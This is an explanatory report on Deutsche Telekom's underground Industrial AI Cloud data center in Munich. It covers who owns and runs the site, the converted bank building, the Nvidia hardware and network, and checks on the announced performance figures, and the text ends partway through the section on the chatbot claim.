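# Building the underground Industrial AI Cloud data center in Munich

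## What was built and who did what

The Industrial AI Cloud is a computing service that Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company, rents to businesses, research institutes and public authorities. Its computers are underground in Munich, beneath the Tucherpark office district, in rooms where HypoVereinsbank ran a data center until June 2024. The computers use nearly 10,000 processors from the American chip company Nvidia to train and run artificial intelligence models and carry out engineering simulations. Telekom announced the service as a €1 billion project and opened it in February 2026 after about six months of work.

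Customers use the machines over a network and pay for the computing they book. A car manufacturer can simulate a crash before testing a real car, and a robot maker can train a controller in a simulated factory. Ferri Abolhassan, who heads Telekom's IT services subsidiary T-Systems, says customers can buy computing power alone, computing power with pre-trained AI models, or a package in which specialists also run the system for them. Telekom's main selling point is location. T-Systems' sales page, *Industrial AI Cloud*, promises that the data stay in a German data center under German and European law, which matters to a manufacturer that does not want its production data on an American cloud provider's machines.

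The companies call the Munich site an "AI factory", a sales term from Nvidia for a data center used mainly to train and run AI models. When Deutsche Telekom first announced the project, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang argued that manufacturers now need two factories, one to make their products and another to produce the AI that runs them.

### How an AI data center differs from an ordinary one

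A data center is a building full of computers in tall metal racks, with electricity, cooling and network cables. In an ordinary data center, the computers mostly do separate jobs. One server might handle a company's payroll while the next runs someone else's website, and if the first fails, the second keeps working. The main processor in such a server is a CPU, which does its tasks largely one after another. A GPU, the type of processor used in Munich, performs many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers developed GPUs to draw computer graphics, but they also suit AI models, which need much the same arithmetic: multiplying very large tables of numbers.

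The bigger difference is that the GPUs work together. Training a large AI model on one chip would take far too long, and the model may not fit in that chip's memory, so engineers spread the job over hundreds or thousands of chips. Usually, each chip processes its own share of the training data and calculates how the model should change. The chips then combine their results, update the model and start the next round. Chips that finish a round early have to wait for the rest, so a slow connection leaves expensive processors idle.

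Nvidia's fifth-generation NVLink connects the eight GPUs inside each of Munich's DGX B200 servers. Data Center Map's directory entry *Polarise AI Hub ONE*, which describes a sister site in Norway, lists the NVLink speed as 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU. For the Munich site's connection to the outside world, Schindera lists four fiber connections of "400 GB" each in *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe*, Telekom's announcement of November 2025. If that means 400 gigabits per second, the usual unit for such lines, the four together carry 0.2 terabytes per second, about one-ninth of what a single GPU can exchange with the others in its server. Links between servers are slower than NVLink but still much faster than an office network. Schindera puts the fiber for connecting the GPUs and the site at 75 kilometers.

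The servers are packed tightly partly because fast links work best over short distances. The chips also draw a lot of electricity, practically all of which turns into heat in the same few racks. Commerz Real's *Bavaria's first AI factory opens in Tucherpark* (2026), a release from one of the site's owners, says this higher density of computing and energy distinguishes an AI factory from a traditional data center. A former bank computing center already has strong floors, secure rooms and a grid connection, but its power distribution and cooling served racks that used much less power, so both have to be replaced to support this density.

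Commerz Real says the Munich site's power draw will gradually rise to 15 megawatts, which it calls typical of a medium-sized data center. A megawatt is a million watts and measures the rate at which a site draws electricity. A household that uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year draws about 0.4 kilowatts on average, so 15 megawatts equals the average draw of about 37,500 such households.

IT load is the electricity that the computers alone use. Pumps, fans, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment add overhead. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the energy the whole facility uses divided by the energy its computers use, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Data Center Map's page on the Munich site, *Polarise AI Hub MUC*, gives a PUE of 1.2, or one unit of overhead for every five units of computing. Commerz Real does not specify whether Munich's 15 megawatts are IT load or the facility's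 total. At that PUE, the whole facility would draw about 18 megawatts if they are IT load, and the computers would get 12.5 if they are the total.

The last term, exaflops, measures speed. One exaflops is a billion billion calculations per second, and Schindera puts the Munich installation at half that speed. Abolhassan says that if all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation per second, they would need "over two years" to match one second of the machine's work, though the exact figure is 62.5 million seconds, or just under two years. A figure in exaflops also depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number, because a GPU can process many more short numbers than long ones in the same time. Telekom doesn't give the precision for the 0.5 exaflops in its announcements, and without it readers can't fairly compare the figure with another site's.

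### From the owners of the site to the seller of the service

The site belongs to two property investors, Commerz Real, a German asset manager that runs the real estate fund hausInvest, and Hines, an American real estate company. They bought it from HypoVereinsbank. According to *Commerz Real and Hines acquire Tucherpark Munich (DE)*, a notice in the property trade press, the deal covered ten buildings, including seven office blocks and a Hilton hotel, and the computing center made up only a small part of the floor space. Neither investor runs computers as a business, so when the bank moved out in 2024, they needed a tenant who could use the empty underground data center.

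That tenant is Polarise, a German data center company. Commerz Real reports that the two owners signed a 13-year lease with Polarise in October 2025. A month later, Polarise (2025) wrote that it is responsible for the specialized infrastructure from the first concept through the power supply "up to the rack", and that it operates this infrastructure afterwards. It installs the equipment in what it calls AI Pods, dense blocks of racks that it compares to a small data center inside a data center. By its account, Polarise provides rack positions with enough electricity and cooling, and Telekom puts the chips into operation.

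Polarise was very young for a job like this, founded in 2024 by former executives of Northern Data, a cryptocurrency mining company that had moved into AI computing. BeBeez's *DDN signs deal with European AI data center hopeful Polarise* (2025), a reprint from the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, reported in July 2025 that the company had not yet opened a data center. By then it had raised roughly €14 million, most of it from a Luxembourg real estate fund. Commerz Real writes that Polarise draws on experience from data centers completed over the past 15 years, which can only refer to its people's earlier careers.

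Polarise's one earlier site is AI Hub ONE, next to Oslo's airport at Gardermoen, and its opening date is uncertain. In an announcement in Tech Show Frankfurt's *Exhibitor Press Releases*, Polarise expected to start operating there in spring 2025. In July 2025 it told DatacenterDynamics that the site would go live in the fourth quarter. Commerz Real later gave 2025 as the opening year, while an undated entry in Data Center Map lists the site as under construction. Directories are often slow to update, and the owners of the Munich site had reason to know their tenant's record, so an opening late in 2025 seems more likely. Either way, Polarise took on Munich with at most one comparable, very recent project behind it.

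Polarise also had to raise its own money. In January 2026 the Australian financial group Macquarie agreed to provide up to €117 million, more than eight times what Polarise had raised by the previous summer. Macquarie (2026) says the money is for fitting out "Polarise's AI data centre" in Munich and for other data center and GPU projects in Germany and the rest of Europe. Neither company has disclosed how much went to Munich.

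T-Systems uses the space and power that Polarise provides, runs the computing platform and sells the service to customers. Commerz Real calls it the "anchor user" of the first stage, meaning the large customer whose commitment makes such a project worth starting. That commitment probably also made the lease easier to sign and finance, since Polarise had a short track record. The contract between T-Systems and Polarise is not public, and its length and price are unknown. The owners' 13-year lease does not show that Telekom has also committed itself for 13 years.

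Nvidia supplies the chips, the servers' basic design, and software for AI and simulation. The software company SAP contributes its platform for business applications, and Siemens contributes its simulation programs. Early customers include the robot maker Agile Robots, the engineering software company PhysicsX, and SOOFI, a German research project that is training an open language model.

### Why "built by Telekom and Nvidia" is shorthand

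Most public accounts of the project credit only Nvidia and Telekom. Abolhassan wrote in November 2025 that the two were "jointly creating" the infrastructure, and that Telekom and T-Systems provide "the connectivity, the data center and cyber security", but he did not mention Polarise. heise online's *Telekom data center with 10,000 Nvidia GPUs being built in Munich* likewise described a data center that Nvidia equips and Telekom connects and operates. T-Systems goes further, stating on its sales page that the chips are in "a Deutsche Telekom data center". This is hard to reconcile with the lease, which names Polarise as tenant and operator.

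In Telekom's opening-day announcement, *Germany's first AI factory for industry officially goes into operation in Munich*, Kühn credits the construction to Telekom "together with NVIDIA and data center partner Polarise" and says that Telekom operates the AI factory. BeBeez's *Deutsche Telekom launches Nvidia AI factory data center in Munich's Tucherpark* (2026), another DatacenterDynamics reprint, says Telekom runs its AI factory "at a data center operated by Polarise". That wording fits the other evidence best. Polarise operates the electrical supply, the cooling and the rooms, while Telekom operates the servers and the service that runs on them. Both companies can truthfully claim to operate the "data center" because the term covers the building as well as the computers inside it.

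The arrangement resembles colocation, in which one company rents out secure space with power and cooling and another brings its own servers. The directory Data Center Map lists "AI Colocation" as what Polarise offers in Munich and names both Telekom and Nvidia as tenants. Telekom's tenancy matches Commerz Real's account, but no company involved has described Nvidia as renting space there, and a directory listing is weak evidence that it does.

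The owner of the servers is harder to identify. GPUs lose value quickly as faster generations arrive, well within the 13-year lease, so their owner carries a different and probably larger risk than the owner of the cooling pipes. Colocation customers normally own or lease their equipment, which suggests that Telekom owns the servers. But Schindera calls the whole project "a one-billion-euro partnership" without saying how the partners divide the sum. Abolhassan was no more specific in the results call that Deutsche Telekom (2026) held with investors in late February, where he said that T-Systems had built the cloud "together with NVIDIA and other partners".

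The best evidence of who paid for the first Nvidia chips came in November 2026, with the announcement of the second stage. The Bayerische Staatszeitung, a Bavarian weekly, published a report by the news agency dpa that Telekom itself was investing almost another €250 million in the site and adding more Nvidia chips. If Telekom pays for the new chips, it very likely paid for the first ones too. This is still an inference, because Telekom could lease the servers from a finance company, or Nvidia could have kept a stake in some of them. Either arrangement would be consistent with everything the companies have published.

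## The underground building

The Munich data center lies under the right bank of the Eisbach, a side channel of the Isar river that runs through the English Garden, a large park near the city center. Commerz Real dates the building to 1991 and says HypoVereinsbank used it until June 2024. It then stood empty for about a year before the conversion started.

Banks had run computers in this quarter long before 1991. Meissner (2020) traces the Tucherpark to Christoph Freiherr von Tucher, who led the board of Bayerische Vereinsbank from 1959 to 1968. Tucher wanted to relieve the bank's headquarters in the old town and to build a technical center for electronic data processing, which no German bank yet had. The bank chose a site by the stream with little on it except a grain mill. It later named the quarter after Tucher, who died in 1968, according to *Zur Geschichte des Tucherparks* (1976). The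 architect Sep Ruf designed most of the buildings. Rathaus Umschau (2021), the city's official bulletin, describes the whole complex as a protected ensemble in which some buildings are also individual monuments.

Two other buildings in the quarter are easy to mistake for the AI data center. One is the bank's original technical center, a listed building by Ruf. Rauch and Meister (2026), managers at Commerz Real and Hines, write that the owners are now renovating it. The other is an office block at Am Eisbach 4, which Ruf designed in 1969 as an administration and computer center for IBM. Bayerische Vereinsbank took it over in 1996, according to the architects allmannwappner's project page, *Revitalization and extension of office building at Tucherpark, Munich*.

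If the bank was still called Bayerische Vereinsbank in 1996, it very likely built the data center under that name in 1991, and its successor, HypoVereinsbank, inherited it. HypoVereinsbank sold the quarter at the end of 2019, as Brühl, Krass and colleagues reported in the Süddeutsche Zeitung. It then used the data center for another four and a half years without owning it.

### Six floors, with AI servers on two

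Commerz Real gives the size as 10,700 square meters on six basement levels. Several other accounts also give six levels, but most of them trace back to the owners, for whom Rauch and Meister work. Job (2026) also reports six in *Wie der neue Tucherpark wird*, a report for the Munich newspaper Abendzeitung, but Meister showed the reporter around. Data Center Map lists the same floors, area and lease term as the owners' release and may have copied them.

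Brühl and colleagues are a better source because they reported six underground floors in October 2025, three months before that release, though only as hearsay. The other useful source is Windeck, who attended the opening and wrote in *Telekom data center to boost German AI performance by half* for heise online that the building extends over "more than five underground floors", which fits six.

The reported depth is also consistent with six floors. *Is this Germany's most advanced AI factory?*, a Deutsche Welle video report (Hirschfeld, 2026), puts the computers 30 meters below ground. Six floors in 30 meters would be five meters each, including the concrete slab between them. That is generous for an office but normal for a data center, which needs space around the racks for cables, pipes and airflow. Three floors would be ten meters each and four would be seven and a half, which would be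 strangely tall for a data center. The depth is not a precise measurement, however. It comes from a summary that Deutsche Welle produced with AI and had a journalist edit, and it could refer to the bottom of the building or to the floor where the racks stand.

The AI servers take up much less than six floors. According to Windeck, four computer rooms on two floors will hold all of the roughly 10,000 chips of the first stage. Rauch and Meister had written a few days earlier that the six floors would receive 10,000 Nvidia processors, which suggests servers on every floor. Windeck's account is more specific and probably right. It also agrees with Deutsche Telekom, which said in November 2025 that the "server park" covers several thousand square meters. Two floors would come to about 3,600 square meters if all six are equally large.

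The computers fill only part of those two floors. Hirschfeld counts 14 of Polarise's pods at 80 square meters each. Together they cover 1,120 square meters, about a tenth of the building and less than a third of two average floors. A second directory entry, Data Center Map's *Munich AI Factory*, is therefore wrong to list all 10,700 square meters as "whitespace", the industry's word for floor area meant for racks. The directory has other errors about this site. Its two entries give different street numbers, and one pairs "München" with a Düsseldorf postcode.

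No company has said what is on the other four floors. Most of that space probably holds the equipment that keeps the computers running, such as transformers, switchgear, batteries, pumps and heat exchangers. The size of this equipment depends on how much electricity the computers use and hardly at all on their floor area, so packing the same computing into fewer racks shrinks only the computer rooms.

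Some people put the number of floors at three or four, but neither the owners nor Telekom has given such a figure, and its origin is unclear. Someone may have mistaken Windeck's four rooms for four floors, though that is only a guess. A remark by Abolhassan in November 2026 could cause similar confusion. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft*, an article for the trade magazine Computerworld, that Abolhassan said demand was so strong that he could easily fill six or seven more floors. He was talking about customers, and the building has no spare floors.

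The figure of two server floors applies only to the first stage. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reported that the second stage will double the number of chips at the same site. Telekom hasn't said whether the new chips will go into the same four rooms or onto a third floor.

### Gutting the old data center

Kühn writes in Telekom's opening announcement that the old data center was "gutted and fundamentally modernized". Gutting normally means tearing out the interior and keeping the structure, here the outer walls, slabs and columns. The companies have otherwise described the work only in outline. Polarise writes that it reuses existing infrastructure, installing its pods and a high-density power supply in it. Kühn also mentions a new fiber connection.

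Job reports that water from the Eisbach cooled the bank's computers through underground pipes and now cools the AI servers. Polarise may have reused the old pipes or laid new ones along the same route. It is also unknown how much of the bank's electrical equipment stayed in place and whether the builders had to strengthen any floors.

The data center began service when politicians opened it on February 4, 2026, but construction was still under way. Windeck reported that customers had already rented the first servers, while the four rooms were "far from being fully completed". Nearly three weeks later, Hirschfeld wrote that renovations were still to come.

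### From a tunnel to a truck entrance

The bank's staff reached the data center through a tunnel under the Eisbach. Commerz Real says that a new above-ground entrance, with a truck driveway and office space, will replace the tunnel. The tunnel was still in use at the opening. A photograph in Deutsche Telekom's *Media kit Industrial AI Cloud* shows chief executive Tim Höttges, Abolhassan and a third manager "in the tunnel to the AI factory". Commerz Real didn't give a completion date for the new entrance or say whether trucks will drive down into the building or unload at street level into a freight elevator.

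Technicians can walk to work through a tunnel from an office across the stream, but a tunnel is a poor route for the hardware of an AI data center. Telekom planned for more than a thousand servers in the first stage alone and has not disclosed how it got them underground. The second stage, which Telekom announced in November 2026 without saying when the chips would arrive, will require another large delivery. Telekom will probably also have to carry out old servers and bring in new ones several times before the 13-year lease ends.

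### What the site gains from being underground

People usually mention physical security first as an advantage of building underground. In general, an underground data center has no windows or outside walls that an intruder could reach or a vehicle could hit, and guards have only a few entrances to watch. Little of this is documented for Munich. Job notes that visitors to the Tucherpark can't see the data center, and Kühn mentions strict security requirements without describing them. Some parts of any underground data center have to stay on the surface, where they are easier to reach. Windeck was able to photograph one of these in Munich, the small weir in the Eisbach that supplies the cooling water.

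If the six floors are equally large, the building takes up about 1,800 square meters of ground, a little over one percent of the 14-hectare quarter. A six-story building above ground with the same floor area would need no more land, but it would be a large, mostly windowless block among protected buildings beside the English Garden, and the owners would have to get it through the planning process. Building underground leaves the surface free, and Job reports that the owners want to put three small residential buildings with about 30 apartments on top.

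Those apartments are part of a plan to turn the former bank offices into a neighborhood with about 600 apartments, renovated offices, a medical center, a supermarket and a rebuilt Hilton hotel. Rauch and Meister expect the apartments by 2029 or 2030. That looks optimistic, since Meister told Job a few days later that only 200 had building rights so far and that housing construction would begin in a second phase.

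The third advantage, cooling with stream water, is well documented and comes from the site's position beside the Eisbach. The surrounding earth does almost nothing to cool the building, because soil conducts heat badly and takes in very little more once the ground next to a warm wall has heated up. A shell of this size and depth has about 7,000 square meters of outer wall and bottom slab. Even if every square meter passed ten watts into the ground, the total would be 70 kilowatts, less than half a percent of the 15 megawatts planned for the first stage. Pumps therefore have to carry practically all of the heat out.

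### What being underground makes harder

The companies' announcements contain no floor loads, ceiling heights, or flood and fire plans, so most of what follows applies general engineering knowledge to the few dimensions that are public.

Weight is a problem in any old building that takes in AI servers. A full rack can easily weigh a tonne and covers about 0.7 square meters, so it puts roughly 1.4 tonnes on each square meter of floor. Engineers commonly design office floors for 200 to 300 kilograms per square meter. A data center from 1991 should support much more than an office, because its designers had to allow for mainframe computers and heavy lead batteries. If a floor is too weak, builders can put steel frames under the racks to spread the load, or space the racks further apart. Every corridor, ramp and elevator on the way in also has to bear the weight of a rack.

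Ceiling height is harder to correct, because a ceiling can't be raised when there is another basement above it. If each floor is about five meters high, the slab might take up half a meter and the racks a little over two. That would leave around two meters for pipes, cable trays and air ducts, which should be ample. But this estimate depends entirely on Hirschfeld's figure of 30 meters, and some floors may well be lower than others.

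Water is the most obvious risk to a building between a stream and a river. If the stream overflows, water can run in through entrances and air shafts. Builders guard against this with raised thresholds, floodgates and pumps that have their own backup power, and the new truck entrance will need such protection too. Groundwater presses on the building constantly, even in dry weather. Munich stands on gravel, which water moves through easily. If the groundwater stood five meters below the surface, it would push up on a slab at a depth of 30 meters with about 25 tonnes per square meter, and the building would have to be heavy enough, or anchored firmly enough, not to float. The best evidence that the shell can cope is that a bank kept its computers there for 33 years, and the owners then found a tenant willing to fill the same rooms with far more expensive ones. This is little evidence of how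 the building would handle a flood worse than any in those years.

Fires are harder to escape underground because smoke rises in the same direction as the people leaving, who may have to climb 30 meters of stairs, about as much as in a ten-story office building. Firefighters have to go down through the same smoke. Designers therefore divide underground buildings into sealed fire compartments, use fans to keep smoke out of the stairwells, and often put the backup batteries in separate rooms. German building rules generally require two independent escape routes from any floor where people work. This gives the owners a reason to keep the old tunnel as an emergency exit after the truck entrance opens, but Commerz Real has not said what will happen to the tunnel.

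According to Bernhard, Höttges said in November 2026 that the second stage would fill the Tucherpark site and that Telekom was already planning a third step. The operator of a data center on open land can build another hall next to the first, but doing so in Munich would mean digging another deep pit beside a stream, in a protected quarter where the owners want to build housing.

The building may run out of power and cooling before it runs out of floor space. The first stage's pods cover about a tenth of the building, and twice as many would cover about a fifth. At the opening, Windeck estimated that the site's power supply and cooling could support 15 to 20 megawatts. The second stage will bring the site's load to 20 megawatts, the top of that range. If the estimate was right, that will use up the available power and cooling, and Telekom could then add computing power only by replacing its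 chips with ones that do more work for the same electricity.

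## The chips, servers and network

The first stage of the Industrial AI Cloud uses two types of Nvidia chip. The DGX B200 server holds B200 chips, which Nvidia designed for training and running large AI models. The RTX PRO Server holds RTX PRO 6000 chips, graphics processors that can also run simulations and smaller AI models. Both chips belong to the Blackwell generation, so T-Systems counts them together as "10,000 Blackwell GPUs" in its flyer *Ready to scale AI smarter?* (2025). But a B200 is several times faster at AI work than an RTX PRO 6000, and Telekom has not published how many it has of each.

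### The two types of server

A DGX B200 is 44 centimeters high, 48 wide and 90 deep. According to Nvidia, it contains eight B200 chips and two ordinary Intel processors, and draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts. The Intel processors run the operating system and prepare the data, while the B200s do nearly all the arithmetic.

A server's eight chips have 180 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,440 in total, which limits the size of the models it can handle. An AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters. If each takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, the server could hold about 720 billion of them. Training takes much more memory because the chips also store the corrections to each parameter and a running record of earlier corrections. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, one server could train a model of up to about 90 billion parameters.

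Nvidia's standard RTX PRO Server also has eight chips. The table compares it with the DGX B200, using figures from Nvidia's DGX B200 page, Lenovo Press (the technical library of the server maker Lenovo), and two Nvidia data sheets, *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025) and one on the RTX PRO Server. An exaflops is 1,000 petaflops, and a petaflops is 1,000 teraflops.

| | B200 | RTX PRO 6000 |
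|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 180 gigabytes | 96 gigabytes |
| Speed of that memory | about 8 terabytes per second | 1.6 terabytes per second |
| Highest listed 4-bit speed | 18 petaflops | 4 petaflops |
| 32-bit speed | 75 teraflops | 120 teraflops |
| Data exchange among a server's eight chips | 14.4 terabytes per second | up to 0.8 terabytes per second |

The B200 is much faster at low-precision arithmetic, which AI models mostly use, and at moving data. The RTX PRO 6000 is faster at 32-bit arithmetic, which is common in graphics and many simulations. It also has special circuits for ray tracing, which calculates how light bounces around a scene. Nvidia's *Where AI and Graphics Converge* recommends it for photorealistic graphics, for generating images and video, and for running trained language models.

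A robot maker could use both types of chip. The RTX chips would simulate a factory hall and render what the robot's cameras would see, and the B200s would train the robot's control model on those images. Engineering programs that need 64-bit precision are better suited to the B200, because Nvidia's graphics chips do 64-bit arithmetic at a small fraction of their 32-bit speed.

T-Systems uses Run:ai, a scheduling program that Nvidia owns, to assign the chips to customers. The program can give a small job part of one chip and a large job many whole servers. Nvidia's standard software for large groups of DGX servers supports several teams within one organization but not several separate customers, according to the company's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*. T-Systems must therefore have added its own way to keep customers apart, perhaps by giving each one whole servers.

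### How hundreds of chips train one model

The SOOFI project, a customer of the data center, trained its language model Soofi S there between March 24 and May 13, 2026, using up to 512 B200 chips in 64 DGX servers. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes the training and is the most detailed public account of the Munich computers in use.

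Soofi S has 31.6 billion parameters but uses only about 3.2 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Most of the parameters are in 23 layers that each contain 128 small sub-networks called "experts". In each of these layers, the model sends a token to six of the 128 experts, plus two that process every token.

Each server held a complete set of experts, divided among its eight chips, so that every chip had 16 of the 128 in each layer. Training then went in rounds:

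1. The 512 chips together took in 3,072 passages of text, six per chip, with 8,192 tokens in each passage. That made about 25 million tokens per round.
2. Whenever a token reached a layer of experts, its chip sent it to the chips in the same server that held the chosen experts, and they sent back their results.
3. Each chip calculated its corrections to the parameters, and the servers combined them over the network before the next round.

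The team ran more than a million rounds and used 253,000 chip-hours, which is about 1.7 seconds per round with all 512 chips running. At that pace the job would have taken three weeks, but it took seven, so the team must have paused at times or used fewer chips.

This traffic ran over two networks. Inside a server, NVLink lets each chip send 0.9 terabytes per second and receive as much at the same time, which adds up to the 1.8 terabytes per second that Nvidia quotes. Between servers, each chip has its own 400-gigabit port on an InfiniBand network, a fast type of network common in supercomputers. Through that port, a chip can send 50 gigabytes per second, one-eighteenth of its speed within a server. Droste and colleagues therefore kept the constant exchange between experts inside each server and used the slower network to combine the corrections.

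In a final phase, the team trained the model on passages of about a million tokens. These were too long for the earlier arrangement, so the team split each one across 16 chips (two full servers).

### The pod

Hirschfeld reported that each pod in Munich holds 512 Nvidia chips. This matches the DGX SuperPOD, Nvidia's published design for large groups of DGX servers, which Windeck named as part of the Munich equipment. Nvidia (2025) builds the SuperPOD from units of 32 servers, so two units contain 64 servers and 512 B200 chips. A Munich pod is therefore very probably two of these units, and the Soofi team's 64 servers probably made up one whole pod.

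In Nvidia's plan, two layers of switches connect the 64 servers, which are split into two units. The first layer has 16 switches, and each server runs eight cables to it, one for each chip. Within a unit, chips in the same position in their servers share a switch, so they can reach each other through that switch alone. Data for a chip in a different position, or in the other unit, travels up to a second layer of eight switches and back down. The servers connect to the first layer through 512 cables, and another 512 connect the two layers, so all the chips can in principle send at full speed at once.

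Nvidia also describes a slightly smaller version with 63 servers and 504 chips, which leaves out one server to free switch ports for the computer that manages the network. The Soofi team's 64 servers suggest that Telekom connected that computer in some other way.

The floor area is plausible too. Nvidia puts two DGX servers in a rack, so a pod needs 32 racks. At about 0.7 square meters each, they would cover 22 square meters, leaving more than two-thirds of the pod's 80 square meters for aisles, switches and cooling equipment. Hirschfeld says a pod does the work of a 1,000-square-meter data center. That comparison depends on the age and type of the other data center, which the summary of the video doesn't specify.

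### From 14 pods to nearly 10,000 chips

Hirschfeld's count of fourteen pods with 512 chips each comes to 7,168 chips, or 896 servers with eight chips each. Kühn gives "nearly 10,000" chips for the whole installation. If so, Hirschfeld's count leaves out about 2,800 chips.

The missing 2,832 chips are most likely RTX PRO chips. Deutsche Telekom planned from the start to reach 10,000 chips with both types of server, and both appear in later descriptions of the hardware. The missing chips would fill 354 eight-chip servers and bring the total to 1,250 servers, which fits the "more than one thousand" that Schindera announced. Telekom certainly bought a second type of card, since Bernhard reports that it has been harder to sell.

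Hirschfeld may instead have counted only the pods that were ready in February, when Windeck found the four computer rooms far from complete. Nineteen pods would hold 9,728 chips, which closely fits "nearly 10,000". If all 19 were B200 pods, their 1,216 servers could draw 17.4 megawatts at full load, but Commerz Real put the planned power for the first stage at 15 megawatts. If that figure is right, several of the pods would have to hold RTX PRO chips, which again implies a similar mix.

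Hirschfeld doesn't give the type of chip in the 14 pods, so one or two of them could still hold RTX PRO cards. The match with Nvidia's B200 design makes this less likely, and the calculations below assume 7,168 B200 chips and about 2,800 RTX PRO chips. In that mix, RTX PRO cards are more than a quarter of the chips but provide only about 8 percent of the installation's 4-bit computing power.

It is also unclear when the last chips arrived. Windeck described the roughly 10,000 chips as the final configuration. T-Systems writes on its sales page that 10,000 "have been installed", but the page is undated and could describe a later month.

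The server area has enough room for all 14 pods. They take up 1,120 square meters, and Abolhassan expected the area to eventually reach 3,000 square meters. The rest has to hold the RTX PRO servers, the storage and the corridors.

### Storage and fiber

Telekom gives the storage capacity as 20 petabytes, or 20,000 terabytes. Abolhassan says this is enough for more than four million HD films, which works out to about five gigabytes per film. Text needs much less space. Soofi S was trained on about 27 trillion tokens, which would take up about 108 terabytes at roughly four bytes per token, or half a percent of the total. Customers' camera recordings from cars or factories and results from detailed simulations can fill storage much faster.

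The 20 petabytes of storage are probably in a shared system separate from the servers. Each DGX B200 comes with eight data drives of 3.84 terabytes, so the drives inside 896 servers would hold 27.5 petabytes. Nvidia's SuperPOD plan calls for shared storage on its own network, able to supply a single server with at least 40 gigabytes per second. Without a separate network, loading data could slow the exchange between the chips.

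A fast connection also makes it quicker to back up a model during long training runs. Engineers regularly save the model's state so that they don't lose weeks of work if a chip fails. For a model like Soofi S, each copy takes up about half a terabyte, which one server could write in 13 seconds at 40 gigabytes per second.

The announced 75 kilometers of fiber give a clue to how fully the pods are connected. If each of the 14 pods follows Nvidia's plan, the networks between the chips need 14,336 cables, and 75 kilometers would allow an average of 5.2 meters per cable, which is reasonable inside a block of 80 square meters. Joining all 14 pods into one equally fast network would, under Nvidia's plan, require a third layer of switches and about 7,200 more cables. These would have to run between rooms and floors. At an average of only 20 meters each, they would need 143 kilometers of fiber, nearly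 twice the announced total.

The pods are therefore probably separate, or joined only by lower-capacity connections. If so, a customer could train a model at full speed on 512 chips but not on all 7,168. This estimate depends on what Telekom counted as a cable. Installers often lay thick cables that contain dozens of fibers, and if the 75 kilometers refers to those, it could be enough for one large network. Telekom has not said how many chips a single customer can combine.

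Telekom's English texts list each of the four external fiber links as "400 GB", which almost certainly means 400 gigabits per second, not gigabytes. Nvidia makes the same mistake in its description of the SuperPOD, which lists a "400GB" plug-in part for a 400-gigabit network.

At that speed, the four links together could fill the 20 petabytes in about 28 hours. A customer's own connection is more likely to limit the transfer speed. A factory with 100 terabytes of recordings and a 10-gigabit connection would need about 22 hours to send them, while the four Munich links could receive the same amount in just over eight minutes.

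### What 0.5 exaflops could mean

Telekom has repeatedly given the installation's speed as 0.5 exaflops without stating the numerical precision. That works out to 50 teraflops for each of the 10,000 chips. A B200's speed depends heavily on precision, rising from 37 teraflops at 64 bits to 75 at 32 bits and several thousand at 8 bits.

The next table multiplies the published speeds for eight B200 chips by 896, the number of servers. The 8-bit and 4-bit figures come from Nvidia (2026), the DGX B200 data sheet. The 64-bit and 32-bit figures come from Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*, which describes the board that holds the eight chips. That summary gives the 32-bit speed as 600 petaflops, which is clearly a misprint for 600 teraflops, since Lenovo Press lists 75 teraflops per chip. The 16-bit figure is Lenovo's per-chip figure multiplied by eight.

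| Precision | One DGX B200 | 896 servers | Compared with 0.5 exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.296 petaflops | 0.27 exaflops | about half |
| 32-bit | 0.6 petaflops | 0.54 exaflops | about the same |
| 16-bit | 18 petaflops | 16 exaflops | 32 times |
| 8-bit | 36 petaflops | 32 exaflops | 65 times |
| 4-bit | 72 petaflops | 65 exaflops | 129 times |

For the three lowest precisions, Nvidia also lists speeds twice as high, up to 144 petaflops per server at 4 bits. They apply only if half of a model's parameters are zero in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip them. Few models meet this condition, so the table uses the lower figures.

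The claim appears to fit 32-bit precision best, but only if the RTX PRO chips are excluded. About 2,800 of them would add 0.34 exaflops at that precision, bringing the total to 0.88. Telekom may have calculated the speed of the DGX servers alone and rounded it down.

Abolhassan compares the installation to a supercomputer, so a 64-bit figure would be the more natural choice for him, because the usual supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic. At that precision, 896 servers reach only 0.27 exaflops, and the RTX PRO chips add almost nothing. Even if all 10,000 chips were B200s, the total would be 0.37 exaflops.

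On its sales page, T-Systems also equates the chips' performance with that of 2.3 million standard desktop computers. Half an exaflops divided by 2.3 million is 217 billion calculations per second, a plausible speed for an office computer's main processor at 32 or 64 bits. This supports a high precision but doesn't show which of the two it is, and T-Systems may have calculated the comparison from the 0.5 exaflops figure without knowing the precision.

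The figure of 0.5 exaflops cannot refer to 8-bit or 4-bit calculations, because at 8 bits 14 DGX servers would reach it and a single pod would deliver 2.3 exaflops. Windeck's report that the site will offer 0.5 exaflops "for AI algorithms" is therefore misleading, since AI models normally run at 16 bits or fewer.

The Soofi training run confirms this. Training takes roughly six calculations per token for each active parameter, so 27 trillion tokens and 3.2 billion active parameters required about 5.2 × 10²³ calculations. The run used 253,000 chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 570 teraflops, more than seven times the B200's highest 32-bit speed. The team trained mainly at 16 bits, and 570 teraflops is about a quarter of the chip's theoretical maximum of 2,250 at that precision. At this rate, one pod does 0.29 exaflops of useful work, and all 14 would do about 4. Telekom's figure therefore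 greatly understates the installation's AI performance.

### Whether 450 million people could use a chatbot at once

To illustrate the 0.5 exaflops, Kühn claims that all 450 million EU citizens could use an AI assistant or chatbot "at the same time". To write one token, a language model needs about two calculations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. A medium-sized model with 10 billion active parameters therefore needs about 20 billion calculations per token.

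Half an exaflops shared among 450 million people gives each of them 1.1 billion calculations per second. That is enough for one token every 18 seconds, so an answer of 200 tokens, about 150 English words, would take an hour.

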